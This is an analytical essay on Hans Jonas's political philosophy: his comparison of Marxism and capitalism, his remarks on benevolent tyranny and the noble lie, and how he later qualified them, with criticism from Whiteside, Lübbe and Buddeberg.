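# Hans Jonas on government: Marxism, capitalism, tyranny and the dispute over his view of democracy

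## Why did Jonas's ethics lead him to ask about forms of government?

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-Jewish philosopher best known for *The Imperative of Responsibility*, a book about the duties that modern technology creates towards people who do not yet exist. Most of the book is moral philosophy, but in the later chapters Jonas asked which political system could get living people to accept sacrifices for distant generations. He doubted that liberal democracy could. He compared Marxism with capitalism, weighed the advantages of a well-meaning tyranny, and wondered whether rulers might have to deceive the public. Readers still disagree about whether he was recommending such measures or warning against them.

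Jonas left Germany after the Nazis took power in 1933 and settled in Palestine, mainly because Jews were losing their civil freedoms, according to Chernilo's *Responsibility* (2017). He fought in the British army from 1940 to 1945, learned afterwards that his mother had died at Auschwitz, and later taught in New York. He was 76 when *The Imperative of Responsibility* came out in German in 1979; the English edition followed in 1984. The book sold more than 200,000 copies in Germany alone, according to Chacón Aguirre's *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age* (2023), and Helmut Schmidt, then the West German chancellor, named it as his holiday reading. Jonas half complained that it owed its success more to the rise of Green politics than to its philosophical arguments. Academic philosophers have paid it less attention than the wider public did.

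### Power and foresight

The argument goes back to Jonas's (1972) *Technology and Responsibility*, a lecture he gave in Los Angeles and later reworked as the book's opening chapter. He argued that earlier moralists assumed people could do little lasting damage to anything except each other. He illustrated this with the chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone*, in which farmers plough the earth every year without exhausting it and fishermen cast their nets without emptying the sea. So ethics dealt with how people treated neighbours who were alive at the same time as them. Nor did people need science to behave well. Kant thought ordinary people could see their duty as clearly as any philosopher.

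Modern technology ended this arrangement. Its effects spread across the planet and accumulate, and many are irreversible. Each generation therefore faces a new situation, in which its predecessors' experience is little help. Jonas thought the most important change was "the excess of our power to act over our power to foresee", and concluded that ignorance of the consequences is itself a reason for restraint.

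Some of Jonas's examples came from medicine. If biologists learned to slow ageing and everyone received the treatment, births would have to fall and the young would become scarce. If only some people received it, somebody would have to choose them, by merit, rank or ability to pay. In another example, schools could give children drugs to make them willing to learn. Even a conscientious person cannot settle such matters alone, and individuals are even less able to solve the problems in Jonas's ecological examples, which concern the growth of production, consumption and population.

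Jonas thought Kant's best-known test of conduct was no help here. Under that test, a person must be able to will the principle of an action as a universal law without contradicting himself. But the idea of humanity ending involves no contradiction, and neither does the idea of people now alive securing their happiness through the misery of their descendants. Eva Buddeberg, in *Verantwortung nach Hans Jonas* ("Responsibility according to Hans Jonas"), objects that another of Kant's formulas, which forbids treating people merely as means, would already rule out destroying humanity. Jonas wanted a new command, his imperative of responsibility, which requires people to act so that the effects of what they do are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He also put it more bluntly: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."

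The word "genuine" means that survival alone does not satisfy the imperative. Jonas wanted to protect both the existence of mankind and its essence, and held that nobody may gamble with either. He allowed that an individual may in some circumstances have a right to commit suicide, but held that mankind has no such right.

### The heuristics of fear

Jonas's heuristics of fear is a method of discovering what people ought to protect by imagining its loss. He thought that people recognise an evil sooner than a good, and Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, notes that Jonas gave Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* as an example. Readers who recoil from Huxley's engineered and contented society learn something about what they value in their own, even if they could not have put it into words beforehand.

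Under this method, a bad forecast counts for more than a good one, because, Jonas argued, the stakes are large and our predictions are weak. He accepted that many alarms would prove false. But he argued that it would be unjust to mock people when the disaster they warned of doesn't happen, since they gave the warning to prevent it and "to have been wrong may be their merit".

People have to educate themselves to feel this kind of fear. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, built his theory of the state on the fear of violent death, which needs no teaching. Jonas was content to rely on that fear in the case of nuclear war, because people now alive know that it threatens them. But slow ecological ruin will strike people whom nobody living will meet, and its beginnings look harmless. He therefore set two duties, first to form an idea of the distant harm and then to let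 that idea move us, which would produce "a spiritual sort of fear".

The need to cultivate this fear already points towards politics. Most people will not feel it at any given time, so a government that asks for sacrifices on behalf of the twenty-third century cannot rely on the feeling that makes a population accept rationing in wartime. Someone has to educate people, and Jonas said that communicating the truth to the public was a job for the art of politics, not for philosophy.

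Jonas admitted that the ecology of his day offered no firm predictions, but replied that a moral principle discovered by imagining a catastrophe does not depend on the catastrophe being likely. That seems right for discovering principles, since a thought experiment need not come true to be instructive. It is less convincing for legislation, because a law that cuts consumption sharply needs some estimate of how near the danger is and how much the cut would help. Buddeberg finds Jonas's rules too vague to guide action, and she quotes his later admission that it was still unclear how to meet so vast a responsibility.

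### From private conduct to public policy

One person's driving or farming does no measurable harm to the biosphere, so giving it up does no measurable good. Technology advances through the actions of huge numbers of people at once. According to Theis (2019), Jonas saw it as driven by competition, population growth, the promise of an ever better life, and governments' wish to rule and control. Every innovation then spreads quickly across the technically developed world. Mankind as a whole therefore grows more powerful, but Jonas thought the individual was more helpless than ever.

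In 1972, Jonas concluded that morality had to enter the making of things, which it had formerly left alone, "in the form of public policy". His imperative applies more to public policy than to private conduct because the damage happens on a larger scale than any individual acts on. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, explains this by distinguishing degrees of power. People use technology, a second-degree power, to redirect the primary powers of nature, and statesmen need a third-degree power to rein in technology.

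Jonas opened the German edition with the image of Prometheus unbound, who needs an ethics to restrain him with "freiwillige Zügel", or voluntary reins (reproduced in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*, 2018). In the political chapters, however, he wrote of "politically imposed social discipline". The two phrases are compatible if people together choose the rules that the law then enforces on each of them. Democratic legislation is supposed to work this way, but Jonas doubted that voters would ever choose rules as strict as he thought necessary.

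It is also unclear who is supposed to obey the imperative. Buddeberg points out that "act" grammatically addresses one person, whereas Jonas elsewhere spoke of "we" as a kind of super-subject, technical civilisation acting as a whole. She cites the philosopher Kurt Bayertz's reply that mankind is not an agent, only many people pursuing their own aims. Much of Jonas's argument can still hold if Bayertz is right, because states, unlike mankind, can make and enforce decisions. But it then matters a good deal what kind of state makes them.

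Jonas saw a problem with elected governments from the start. They are accountable to people now living, and only present interests can influence them. "The non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless," he wrote. By the time the victims can complain, the culprits will be dead. Meanwhile, restraint burdens people who can vote. Jonas asked, "What force shall represent the future in the present?" but he postponed the question because he thought one must first know what such a force ought to stand for. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he spent four chapters on that theory and returned to the political question in the fifth, which includes a section headed "Is Marxism or Capitalism Better Fitted to Counter the Danger?"

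The argument about representation shows that elections give the unborn no voice, but not that any other arrangement would give them one. A dictator also lives in the present, and so do the soldiers and officials whose loyalty he needs. To conclude that some alternative is better than elected government, one must also assume that rulers who are free from voters would use their freedom for the sake of the future. Jonas's picture of the responsible ruler makes that assumption easier to accept than it should be.

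### The parent and the statesman

Jonas saw a parent's care for a child as the original case of responsibility. He thought a newborn only has to breathe for the people around it to know that they must look after it. The child has made no agreement with them and offers nothing in return. Toya (2021), in *The Foundation of the Imperative of Responsibility in Hans Jonas*, identifies two conditions for such a duty: the other being is vulnerable, and it is within my power. Future generations meet both conditions, because they cannot bargain with us and we can ruin the world they will live in.

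Jonas paired the parent with the statesman, who chooses a responsibility that parents have by nature. Neither needs the agreement of those in his care. Jonas wrote that in thinking about our successors, we consult an "ought" that stands above them and us, not their wishes. He had good reason, since the present generation can shape what later generations want, and people whom we had deprived of human dignity might be content. For Jonas, their failure to protest would be "the gravest accusation" against us.

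This is a persuasive account of duties to the unborn, because nobody can consult them. But a statesman also governs living people, who are not in the position of a newborn. A mother can make a four-year-old take his medicine without his consent, and he cannot replace her. Adult citizens can question the government's view of a problem, propose another solution, or decide that a minister is incompetent. A ruler who thinks of himself as their parent can use that belief to justify ignoring them. Chacón Aguirre sees in Jonas's ethics an evident danger of Platonic guardianship, meaning rule by people who claim to know what is truly human.

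The comparison also has a gap concerning motive. Jonas called parental care "the only class of fully selfless behavior supplied by nature", and a minister considering the year 2300 has no such natural feeling to draw on. Jonas therefore needed the heuristics of fear, an education that rulers presumably need as much as the people they govern.

Some of what Jonas wrote supports the opposite conclusion. Chernilo reads him as saying that we owe future people the chance to govern their own lives, and argues that anyone who values self-government so highly should be slower to condemn democratic decisions. A government that permanently abolished its citizens' freedom to secure their survival would leave future people a life that falls short of Jonas's own standard of "genuine" human life. But this standard limits what rulers may do without making them answerable to anyone.

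### The liberal state and the emergency

Jonas also objected to the liberal idea of the state. In a passage that Dinneen quotes, he argued that since Machiavelli people have stopped thinking of the state as a moral institution. Liberals regard it as a useful device that protects individuals' safety, leaves the widest possible room for the free play of forces, and stays out of private life. Citizens hear a great deal about the rights the state must secure for them and little about the duties it may demand, which makes it hard for such a state to tell them that they consume too much.

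This criticism applies more to liberalism than to elections. Voters do impose heavy duties on themselves, such as taxes and military service. An emphasis on rights does not always work against the future either. Germany wrote responsibility for future generations into its constitution in 1994, the year after Jonas died. In 2021, as Chacón Aguirre recounts, the Federal Constitutional Court appealed to fundamental rights when it ruled against a law that failed to protect the future adequately. These events suggest that Jonas underrated how courts could use rights to protect the future, though a court ruling does not by itself make people consume less.

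Everything in the political chapters also depends on Jonas's assumption, stated on page 140 of the English edition, that "we live in an apocalyptic situation", with universal catastrophe ahead "if we let things take their present course". He mainly meant the danger from growing production, consumption and population, not nuclear war. He thought this growth would push nature past certain thresholds, after which the damage would continue by itself. People therefore had to limit themselves before the damage forced them to.

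Jonas was asking which government could cope with an emergency, and a reader who doesn't believe there is one need not accept the rest of his argument. He conceded that all the quantitative forecasts were uncertain, yet in the political chapters he reasoned as though the worst of them were correct. He did so because of his heuristics of fear, the rule that bad forecasts should be given more weight. The rule is defensible for approving a new technology, where excessive caution usually only delays a benefit. But when the choice is between political systems, excessive caution can deprive people of their freedom, and the rule gives no obvious way to weigh that loss against the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent.

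## Did Jonas think Marxism or capitalism better able to restrain technology?

In *Principio de la responsabilidad*, the Spanish edition of the book, Jonas began his comparison with the Baconian ideal, the aim of using science to master nature for human benefit. He thought this ideal had become dangerous because it had succeeded so well in multiplying both goods and people. Unlike a population of constant size, which can at some point say "enough", a growing one has to say "more". He saw the "free" economies of the industrial West as the source of this expansion, so he looked to communism as the alternative. He asked only which system could avert a catastrophe by curbing technology, an aim he considered foreign to both, and not which offered the better life.

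### Two heirs of Bacon

Marxists were no less attached to the Baconian ideal than capitalists. Jonas thought it was no coincidence that socialism arose with machine production. Before modern industry, sharing everything equally would only have made everyone poor, and that prospect would not have inspired a revolution. *The Relationship Between Economy, Technology and Nature in the Capitalist and Marxist Utopia According to Hans Jonas* (Michelis, 2024) quotes him as saying that "only the magnitude of the prize awaiting the proletariat made the revolution worthwhile". Wherever communists took power, they industrialised, hoping to catch up with the capitalist countries and then overtake them. Michelis gives Stalin's five-year plans as an example.

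Jonas thought capitalists had carried out Bacon's programme irrationally and unjustly, but that its success would have led to excess in any society, since no society consists of sages. Marxism interested him for its attitude to time. Marxists asked people to make sacrifices now for the future of mankind as a whole, and where they governed they could enforce the demand.

Jonas stated before arguing the point that Marxists could control technology better than capitalists only if they gave up utopia and worked to prevent disaster instead of promising salvation. The classless society would then be a condition of mankind's survival rather than the fulfilment of its dreams. He conceded that such a Marxism would be almost unrecognisable.

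### The advantages in theory

Jonas expected an economy that produces for need instead of profit to waste less. Planners who consider what the whole population requires can avoid the losses that competition causes, and they have no reason to create demand for things nobody wanted before. But this assumes that they are competent and have sensible ideas about what people need. If a government decides that it needs weapons, for example, production for need can use up as much as production for profit.

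Jonas also recognized the defects of central bureaucracy, including blunders at the top and servility below. A planned economy carries out wrong orders as reliably as right ones, and people who have lost the habit of improvising are slow to correct them. He granted that capitalism had supplied goods better, though wastefully, and that the pursuit of profit gives firms "an intrinsic motive to thrift at the source", since a company loses money when it wastes materials, whereas an official loses nothing. He thought the only certain gain from abolishing profit was that it removes a motive for inventing new wants.

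He next listed central power, which lets a communist leadership impose unpopular measures without consent. But he doubted that terror could obtain lasting sacrifices, so he thought people also had to identify with their government. He saw an advantage here in communist morality, which taught people to live and make sacrifices for the whole. The revolution's founders had lived frugally, and he thought even lip service to their example was worth something. People used to going without for the sake of future wealth might shift almost imperceptibly to doing so to prevent extreme poverty.

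This advantage depends on the frugality being voluntary, and Jonas could not show that it was. Soviet and Chinese citizens consumed less than people in the West, but their economies also supplied less. Early capitalists had been ascetic too, and the habit disappeared once they prospered. Jonas saw no reason for it to last longer under communism. He gave China the best prospects because it had started last and abundance had had little time to corrupt it. Neither country had yet shown that it would give up prosperity to benefit foreigners, as opposed to its own descendants.

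Marxists also made sacrifices with an enthusiasm that Jonas could not find in the capitalist world. He thought people there would not give up their comforts before they had to without a new mass religious movement. But the Marxists' enthusiasm had been for a splendid future, and it was uncertain how long it would last if the goal became "humanity tightening its belt" (Jonas, quoted by Dinneen). Hiding the change of goal from them might preserve it, and this thought led Jonas to his remarks about deceiving the public.

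The last advantage is equality. If everyone bears the cuts, nobody has reason to suspect that they serve the privileged. In a class society people do suspect this, usually with good reason, and the government then has to use force. Jonas thought even an imagined injustice could make a policy of restraint fail. So equality had to be as real as possible, and party members had to be visibly honest. He admitted that in practice communist officials took extra for themselves, that some regions and nationalities did better than others, and that people had no control over those above them.

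Jonas conceded that democracy would change the comparison, because voters can call their representatives to order. But he had already set democracy aside as unfit, at least for the time being, to carry out a policy of renunciation, and said he was regretfully comparing only forms of "tyranny". His interim conclusion is therefore narrower than the heading "Is Marxism or Capitalism Better Fitted to Counter the Danger?" suggests. He found that Marxism surpassed other dictatorships in discipline and public trust, provided that its rulers agreed on what the danger required, a condition he called extremely hypothetical.

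### Communist states in practice

In the next section, "Examining the Abstract Chances in the Concrete", Jonas asked whether actual communist governments were likely to use these advantages. He found that abolishing private profit had not abolished the pursuit of gain, because a whole state can pursue it at the expense of other countries. A powerful communist state might exploit foreign raw materials as brutally as any colonial power. Prosperous capitalist neighbours made restraint harder still, because communist governments had to offer their own people something comparable and keep up in an arms race that consumed enormous resources. Jonas concluded that every modern industrial society, including the Soviet Union, sins against the Earth.

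Jonas's most specific example is China's advice to Third World countries at the 1974 population conference in Bucharest. China seemed to be limiting its own population growth successfully, but it told them not to let the "imperialists" talk them into doing the same. The Chinese argued that slower growth would calm global tensions too early, to the imperialists' benefit. Jonas thought this cynical, and perhaps worse for the environment than economic exploitation. China's advice showed that a government could understand the population problem and apply that knowledge only at home.

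A defender of communism could answer that national selfishness would end once the whole world was socialist. Jonas replied that such a world could come about only through a world war, and that it made no sense to cause a sudden catastrophe to avoid a gradual one. Even if it came about peacefully, people in rich regions would resent a world government that made them give things up, and people in poor regions would resent one that stopped their progress. Economic growth could keep both fairly content by giving everyone something, but growth had to stop. Without it, Jonas expected separatist movements, and he saw no reason why socialist republics would not go to war with each other.

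Jonas was especially struck by the communist faith in technology, which he thought almost religious and stronger than anything in the West. He remembered the early Soviet slogan "socialism is electrification" and the celebration of tractors and new factories. Later, the authorities in Moscow officially condemned the idea of natural limits to population as bourgeois and declared that socialist science could feed any number of people. Jonas also saw a sign that communists believed a planned society could remake even human biology in the affair of Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist whose mistaken theory of heredity became official doctrine. He expected communists to have fewer scruples about genetic engineering than Westerners, who were still somewhat influenced by religion and tradition.

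Jonas thought the attraction of utopia was the greatest obstacle to restraining technology under Marxism. Marxists held that a just society would release human potential that class divisions had always suppressed. Jonas did not accuse them of wanting only material comfort, but they did regard material well-being as a precondition of this liberation. A convinced Marxist therefore has a duty to pursue plenty, beyond the ordinary desire for comfort. Jonas believed the world could no longer sustain this pursuit. Even a radical redistribution of existing wealth would not end poverty in the poorest regions, and the rich countries would have to accept less, so promising them more was a mistake.

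### Bloch and the verdict

Jonas took Ernst Bloch, author of *The Principle of Hope*, more seriously than any other Marxist utopian. Bloch held that true humanity was still to come, and expected technology to remove drudgery until work and hobbies were the same thing. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas argued that raising living standards everywhere, even just to the level of developed countries, would exhaust fossil fuels, while nuclear energy would give off enough heat to disrupt the climate. A much smaller population could escape these limits, but reducing it far enough might take "monstrous measures".

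Jonas also thought Bloch's ideal was false in itself. People whose work nobody needed would know that it made no real difference whether they did it well, badly or not at all, and they would lose their dignity. He also rejected the idea that genuine humanity is still to come, because he thought human beings have been genuine all along, in their wretchedness as well as their greatness.

The objection to the ideal itself matters politically because an energy shortage would justify only postponing the ideal. A leader who still believed in abundance would return to growth as soon as he thought it possible. Jonas therefore wanted leaders to abandon the ideal altogether, and said that only this would give them the moral and intellectual freedom to make the necessary decisions.

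Jonas thus thought that Marxism could help a government shrink a rich country's economy if it gave up utopia. It could offer a habit of discipline, a morality of frugality and a credible claim that everyone was sharing the burden. But he doubted that existing communist governments would use these advantages for the planet instead of for themselves, or that Marxists could do without the promise of plenty. He even thought that pragmatists with no ideology would find it easier to accept contraction. Michelis goes further than Jonas when she writes that the Soviet Union "could have easily managed" its technology if Marxism had renounced utopia, but the rivalry with capitalist states, the bureaucracy and national self-interest would all have remained.

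### The fairness of the comparison

The political theorist Kerry Whiteside objects that Jonas compared real democracies with an idealised communism. Dinneen, who reports the objection, replies that Jonas did consider communism's difficulties in practice, and cites his discussion of real regimes on pages 151 to 160 of the English edition. Dinneen is right, and Jonas expresses reservations about bureaucracy and corruption even earlier, where he discusses communism's advantages.

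But Whiteside still has a point. Jonas imagined a reformed Marxism that no longer promised abundance, and asked what it could achieve. He never did the same for democracy or the market. He did not consider, for instance, a capitalist country that taxed pollution heavily, or one whose constitution restricted what a majority could do to the environment. Such a country may be unlikely, but so is a communist party that has given up abundance. Jonas dismissed democracy in little more than an aside, because he thought present interests always prevail in it.

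His examination of real communist states also lacks important evidence, because he discussed their ideology, population policy and rivalry with the West but gave no figures on how much they polluted. Hermann Lübbe, a German philosopher and defender of the market economy, supplied some in Via Regia's *Der Markt, die Moral und die Demokratie* ("The Market, Morality and Democracy", 1999). Lübbe wrote that Jonas had expected socialism, on its own principles, to guide civilisation in an ecologically healthier way than liberal systems could, but "the exact opposite" happened. In 1989 East Germany's largest chemical complex, at Bitterfeld, had only mechanical treatment for its waste water. The Elbe carried about seventeen times as much pollution as the Rhine, although the two rivers were comparably industrialised. East Germans also used more than 1.3 times as much electricity at home as West Germans,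 despite having far fewer appliances.

Lübbe argued that this failure followed from the socialist system itself. To economise originally meant to keep house carefully, and people do that only with things they experience as scarce. He thought only a market order could make people feel the scarcity of natural goods. Central planners also can't process all the information they would need to match production to what people need in a complex modern society.

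These figures are strong evidence against the claim that production for need saves resources. Lübbe was less fair to Jonas, who had himself pointed out that state enterprises lack a reason to keep costs down. Lübbe's explanation also works best for goods that somebody owns and sells. A factory has to pay for its coal, but it can dump waste in a river for free unless a government charges for this or forbids it. Jonas had observed that profit makes production rational and consumption irrational, and a country with efficient factories may still use more resources every year. The East German record shows that communism was more wasteful, but not that markets can reduce consumption, which was what Jonas was asking for.

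Jonas discussed the collapse of communism in Europe in an interview with Esprit, *Responsabilidad y perplejidad* (1994), which came out after his death. When the interviewers said that he had brought the advantages of communist societies to light, he replied that he had only weighed them. But he admitted that he had thought a planned economy better placed in some respects, because it could hold down consumption and so treat nature with more moderation. It had proved incapable of this. Pollution was much worse in the East than in the capitalist West, which he called a great surprise, and he said he still did not really understand why the attempt had failed so miserably.

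Jonas had already given much of the explanation in his own book, where he described officials with nothing to lose from waste, subjects who could not hold them to account, and an arms race that encouraged reckless use of resources. His surprise suggests that he had given these reservations less weight than the theoretical advantages, which lends some further support to Whiteside's objection.

Jonas told Esprit that the market economy had enormously aggravated the environmental crisis, and that its victory over communism did not show it could master the problem. He also would not say that communism's bankruptcy had proved the market, and the democratic governments that go with it, to be the right arrangement for the long run. He wished this were so, but he could not be sure and did not think anyone could.

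## What did Jonas say about tyranny, elites and deception, and how did he later explain it?

Jonas took tyranny seriously in 1979 because of four claims, which he made at different points in the political chapters:

1. Mankind can avert a catastrophe only if people in the rich countries soon accept heavy sacrifices.
2. Majorities favour present interests and will not vote for these sacrifices in time.
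3. An autocrat can impose unpopular measures without the consent of the people affected.
4. Only an elite can take on responsibility for the distant future, both morally and intellectually.

If all four are true, a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights", in the words Dinneen quotes, has a better chance of averting the catastrophe than an elected government. Such a tyrant would face no more checks on his power than any other dictator, and would differ only in his knowledge and intentions.

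Jonas asserted all four premises, the last on page 263 of the German edition. But he did not call on anyone to set up such a government, and he said he regretted having only tyrannies to compare. He endorsed compulsion as a fallback, since he thought people would have to live more modestly, "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". Endorsing compulsion does not necessarily mean endorsing tyranny, because democracies also compel people, for example to pay taxes.

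The fourth premise alone does not support tyranny. Scientists who understand a danger better than the public can advise an elected government, and they need power over that government only if voters will never listen, so the argument depends mainly on the second premise. It is also unclear how far Jonas meant to take the fourth. In her chapter of the collection by Nielsen-Sikora and Gordon (2017), *Hans Jonas*, Buddeberg cannot tell whether he held mankind as a whole responsible for the future or only a small political elite, "however legitimated".

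### Deceiving the public

Jonas discussed deception briefly, on pages 149 to 151 of the English edition. He wondered how a government could keep people enthusiastic about sacrifice once it could no longer promise them plenty. He suggested that political science might need "a new Machiavelli", who would have to teach "in strict esotericism", meaning only to initiates. The original Machiavelli had advised princes on when to break their word. Jonas then brought up the noble lie from Plato's *Republic*, in which the rulers tell citizens that a god mixed gold, silver or baser metals into their souls, so that everyone will accept his place in the city.

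Jonas had two falsehoods in mind. Rulers could keep promising utopia to win support for austerity, which would use fear "under the mask of the principle of hope". A government might, for example, ask for twenty years of rationing in return for abundance that its ministers knew would never come. Rulers could also pretend that everyone was making equal sacrifices. Where real equality was missing, he wrote, "it must look that way".

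Jonas preferred honesty but did not rule out lying to the public. As Dinneen quotes him, he called mass deception a "dangerous game" and said only that it was perhaps all that politics would eventually have to offer. If people cannot bear the truth, he wrote, "the good lie must do service". But he then doubted that they cannot bear it. "Perhaps the grim truth can also inspire," he wrote, "and not just the few but eventually the many as well", and he called this the better hope in dark times.

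Even the conditional claim is hard to accept. The rulers themselves would decide whether the public could bear the truth, and a public they had deceived could not tell them they were wrong. The lie would also defeat Jonas's own method, because people who believe abundance is coming have no reason to learn the fear he wanted to teach them. And since he thought even an imagined injustice could ruin a policy of restraint, a government caught faking equality would be worse off than one that had admitted to some inequality. Jonas also called for a secret teaching in a book anyone could buy, so either he did not expect rulers to act on the suggestion or he had not thought it through.

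### The Peace Prize speech

Jonas received the Peace Prize of the German book trade in 1987. In *Laudatio*, the speech honoring him at the ceremony, the philosopher Spaemann (1987) said that the conditions of mankind's survival do not depend on how people vote. But he added that nobody has privileged access to knowledge of those conditions, so people have to discuss them and reach an understanding. This second point counts against handing power to an elite, however well informed.

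Jonas answered his critics in his speech of thanks, "Technology, Freedom and Duty". He began with who must act, and addressed the rich industrial countries first because they had built modern technology and consumed most of what it produced. He thought it would be obscene to preach care for the environment to the hungry. He still held that only political power could tame technology. In a parliamentary democracy that power comes from the people, so he concluded that political freedom places the new duty on each citizen. He had said nothing this clear in 1979 about who was supposed to obey the imperative of responsibility.

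Jonas kept the second premise of the old argument, that majorities will not choose foresight voluntarily. But he added that political freedom depends on their doing so, because unrestrained self-indulgence would end in a general bankruptcy that would destroy freedom too.

Jonas then complained that readers had taken his remarks about the "spectre of tyranny" as a recommendation. He said he had meant to warn that extreme situations leave no room for the cumbersome procedures of democracy, and that "we must not let it come to that in the first place".

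This explanation fits some of what Jonas had written, such as his regret at comparing only tyrannies and his hope for the grim truth, but it fits other passages less well. In the speech, the extreme situation lies in the future and voters can still prevent it, whereas in the book he had already set democracy aside for the time being and placed the "apocalyptic situation" in the present. By that phrase he meant living under the threat of catastrophe, which leaves time to act, but a reader in 1979 could reasonably have thought that he considered the time for democratic methods almost over.

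In the warning, Jonas also conceded that democracy would have no room in an extreme situation. He did not say that tyranny would be wrong then, or that it would fail. A critic who objected to his low opinion of democracy in emergencies would therefore find it repeated in the speech, although he now advised saving democracy by acting early.

### Education without leaders

Jonas's first suggestion was to educate the public. He wanted experts, moved by their consciences, to come together voluntarily. They would have to work in groups, since no single discipline covers the problems, and their tireless explanations could build up enough pressure from public opinion that even the reluctant would yield. He had in mind something very sober, not, "God forbid", charismatic leaders. It was already happening in America and Europe, where experts free from any suspicion of self-interest were voicing their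 concerns across national borders.

These experts resemble the elite of 1979 in knowledge and motive, but they have no power to command. Jonas no longer argued that those who know more should rule, and he no longer assumed that voters could never be persuaded. He was still optimistic about the experts. Scientists have employers and careers, and they disagree with one another, so the public cannot always tell which of them have no personal stake.

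Jonas relied partly on explanation, but he also expected smaller catastrophes to frighten people into accepting restraint. He said that the nuclear accident at Chernobyl and the dying forests had already influenced most people more than all the preaching of abstract foresight. He found it unflattering to mankind that it needed such shocks, but they were part of his hope. Because pollution crosses borders, he thought they might even unite the capitalist West and the communist East against a common danger.

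### Constitutional limits

Jonas thought that spontaneous education would not be enough in the long run, so any consensus it produced had to be secured in constitutional law. He admitted that he was not versed in this field and was passing on what a competent person had told him. A constitution could remove from market control new technologies with especially serious and perhaps irreversible effects on future generations. Only the legislature could approve them, and long moratoria and qualified majorities (more than a simple majority) would make approval difficult. Constitutions already protect individuals' basic rights, and this one would also protect society's basic duties towards the future, under the rule that whatever the law does not expressly permit is forbidden.

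Spaemann had recommended a similar reversal in his address. If an action might cause widespread and irreversible damage to life on Earth, he wanted people to prove it harmless before going ahead, instead of waiting for others to prove it harmful.

Suppose a company has bred a microbe that eats plastic waste, and nobody could recall it after its release. In a parliament of 600 members, 330 of them, or 55 per cent, want to allow it. Under simple majority rule, the company releases the microbe. Under the proposed two-thirds rule, supporters need 400 votes, so it remains forbidden.

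It remains forbidden only because the law already forbade it. If the law allowed everything that parliament had not banned, and required two thirds for a ban, the 270 opponents would be 130 votes short and the company could go ahead. A qualified majority protects the status quo, so Jonas's rule about express permission matters as much as the number of votes. During a five-year moratorium on the vote, biologists could test the microbe in sealed tanks, and the number of supporters might rise from 330 to 450 or fall to 150.

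A benevolent tyrant doesn't have to count votes. If he knows that the microbe is dangerous, he forbids it even when 90 per cent of people want it, and if he knows that it is safe, he allows it even when the two-thirds rule would have kept it out. He does better than parliament in both cases, but only because he is right by assumption. If he is wrong, neither the 330 nor the 270 can stop him. Under the two-thirds rule, the more likely mistake is keeping out useful inventions, which Jonas could accept given his heuristics of fear.

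Greisch, Gillen and Jonas (1991), in *De la gnosis al Principio responsabilidad*, discussed an existing institution of roughly this kind: the ethics committees at large hospitals and medical schools in the United States, which have to approve research projects before they begin. Jonas granted that such bodies could become bureaucratic. But when people complained that the committees took up researchers' precious time, he answered "so much the better", and he wanted more of them.

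### What the limits leave out

Jonas saw the main weakness of the constitutional proposal. It would apply only to specific new developments, not to the harm already under way. He had opened the speech with the dying Faust, who wins new land from the sea in Goethe's play, and had said that a more dangerous flood now rages inside the dyke and pours outwards. He now said that this flood keeps rising even without new inflow. Governments intervened only occasionally, for example with rules on waste disposal, and usually after people could see and feel the damage.

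The invented parliament might next consider rationing petrol. People already drive and need no new permission to do so. If only 180 members support rationing, the proposal fails under any rule. If 330 support it, it would pass by a simple majority but fail if all weighty decisions required two thirds. The two-thirds rule, which keeps out new dangers, would then also protect an existing one. The benevolent tyrant could order the rationing without a vote.

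The constitutional rules can stop a society from doing something new, which makes them a good answer to people who think that democracies must approve every profitable invention. But they cannot make a society give up something it already enjoys. They therefore do not replace autocracy in the argument of 1979, where Jonas had turned to it because it could impose such sacrifices.

Jonas admitted that he had no replacement. To prevent the distant disaster, people would have to change how they live, and with it the whole economy that depends on their consumption. He did not know how to do this without causing another disaster, such as mass unemployment, that would frighten people more. He left it to economists to find a way to avoid both. This would certainly mean giving up some market freedom, he said, but political freedom could survive. That was a change of emphasis from 1979, though he offered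 no argument for it.

### A pause of freedom

Jonas went further in an essay on the foundations of an ethics for the future, which he included in his 1992 collection *Philosophische Untersuchungen und metaphysische Vermutungen* ("Philosophical Investigations and Metaphysical Conjectures"). On pages 145 and 146 he accepted a temporary "pause" of freedom if the alternative was extinction. Collections often include older lectures, so the publication date does not show that he wrote the essay after his 1987 speech, or that he changed his mind about democracy in either direction.

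The two texts are also compatible. In the speech Jonas distinguished the freedom that belongs to human beings as a species, which can perish only with them, from political freedom, a rare historical form of it that people can forfeit. Someone who accepts this distinction can think it right to suspend political freedom for a time so that beings capable of freedom continue to exist. Jonas warned against letting things get that far, but he would have accepted a temporary suspension if they did.

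The speech, however, gives a reason to doubt that this pause in freedom would ever end. Jonas said that there was no cure-all for the technological predicament, that even the remedies would need new technology with new risks, and that mankind would probably have to live under the threat of calamity forever. If the danger is permanent, a government that may suspend freedom for as long as the danger lasts would never have to restore it. For the suspension to be only a pause, Jonas would have had to limit it to a particular emergency and let someone other than the ruler declare it over.

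Nobody fills this role in his account of responsibility. In a passage from the same collection, which Buddeberg quotes, he wrote that a person must answer to "the being of the whole in its integrity", not to God or an earthly court. This may inspire an individual with a conscience, but it would leave a ruler accountable to nobody who could remove him.

### The late interviews

In his last years, Jonas grew less sure which political system could restrain technology effectively and for long. He told Greisch and colleagues that he was groping in the dark on this question. He took population as the most elementary case. He believed that growth had to stop and that couples should have no more than two children, but he thought democracies had only weak means to achieve this, since it concerned people's bedrooms. He said that knowing something must be done is very different from knowing what to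 do. He did not propose compulsion and had no acceptable solution to offer.

Jonas gave his interview to Esprit after the Rio environmental conference of June 1992, in the last months of his life. He repeated his old complaint that elections favour short-term interests, but when he asked himself what would be better than democracy in this respect, he answered that he had no idea. He still held the second premise of his 1979 argument but no longer drew the same conclusion from it.

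The interviewers suggested that protecting nature might itself depend on democratic agreement, because countries would have to reach an understanding and give up selfish interests. Jonas called this an excellent argument and agreed that a freely reached consensus would be the best basis. But it would have to be worldwide, and he did not see how rich and poor countries could achieve that. He saw no alternative either, and thought an honest philosopher had to admit to being perplexed. He still insisted on a duty not to give in to fatalism, because giving up ensures the fate people ought to prevent.

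### The German constitution

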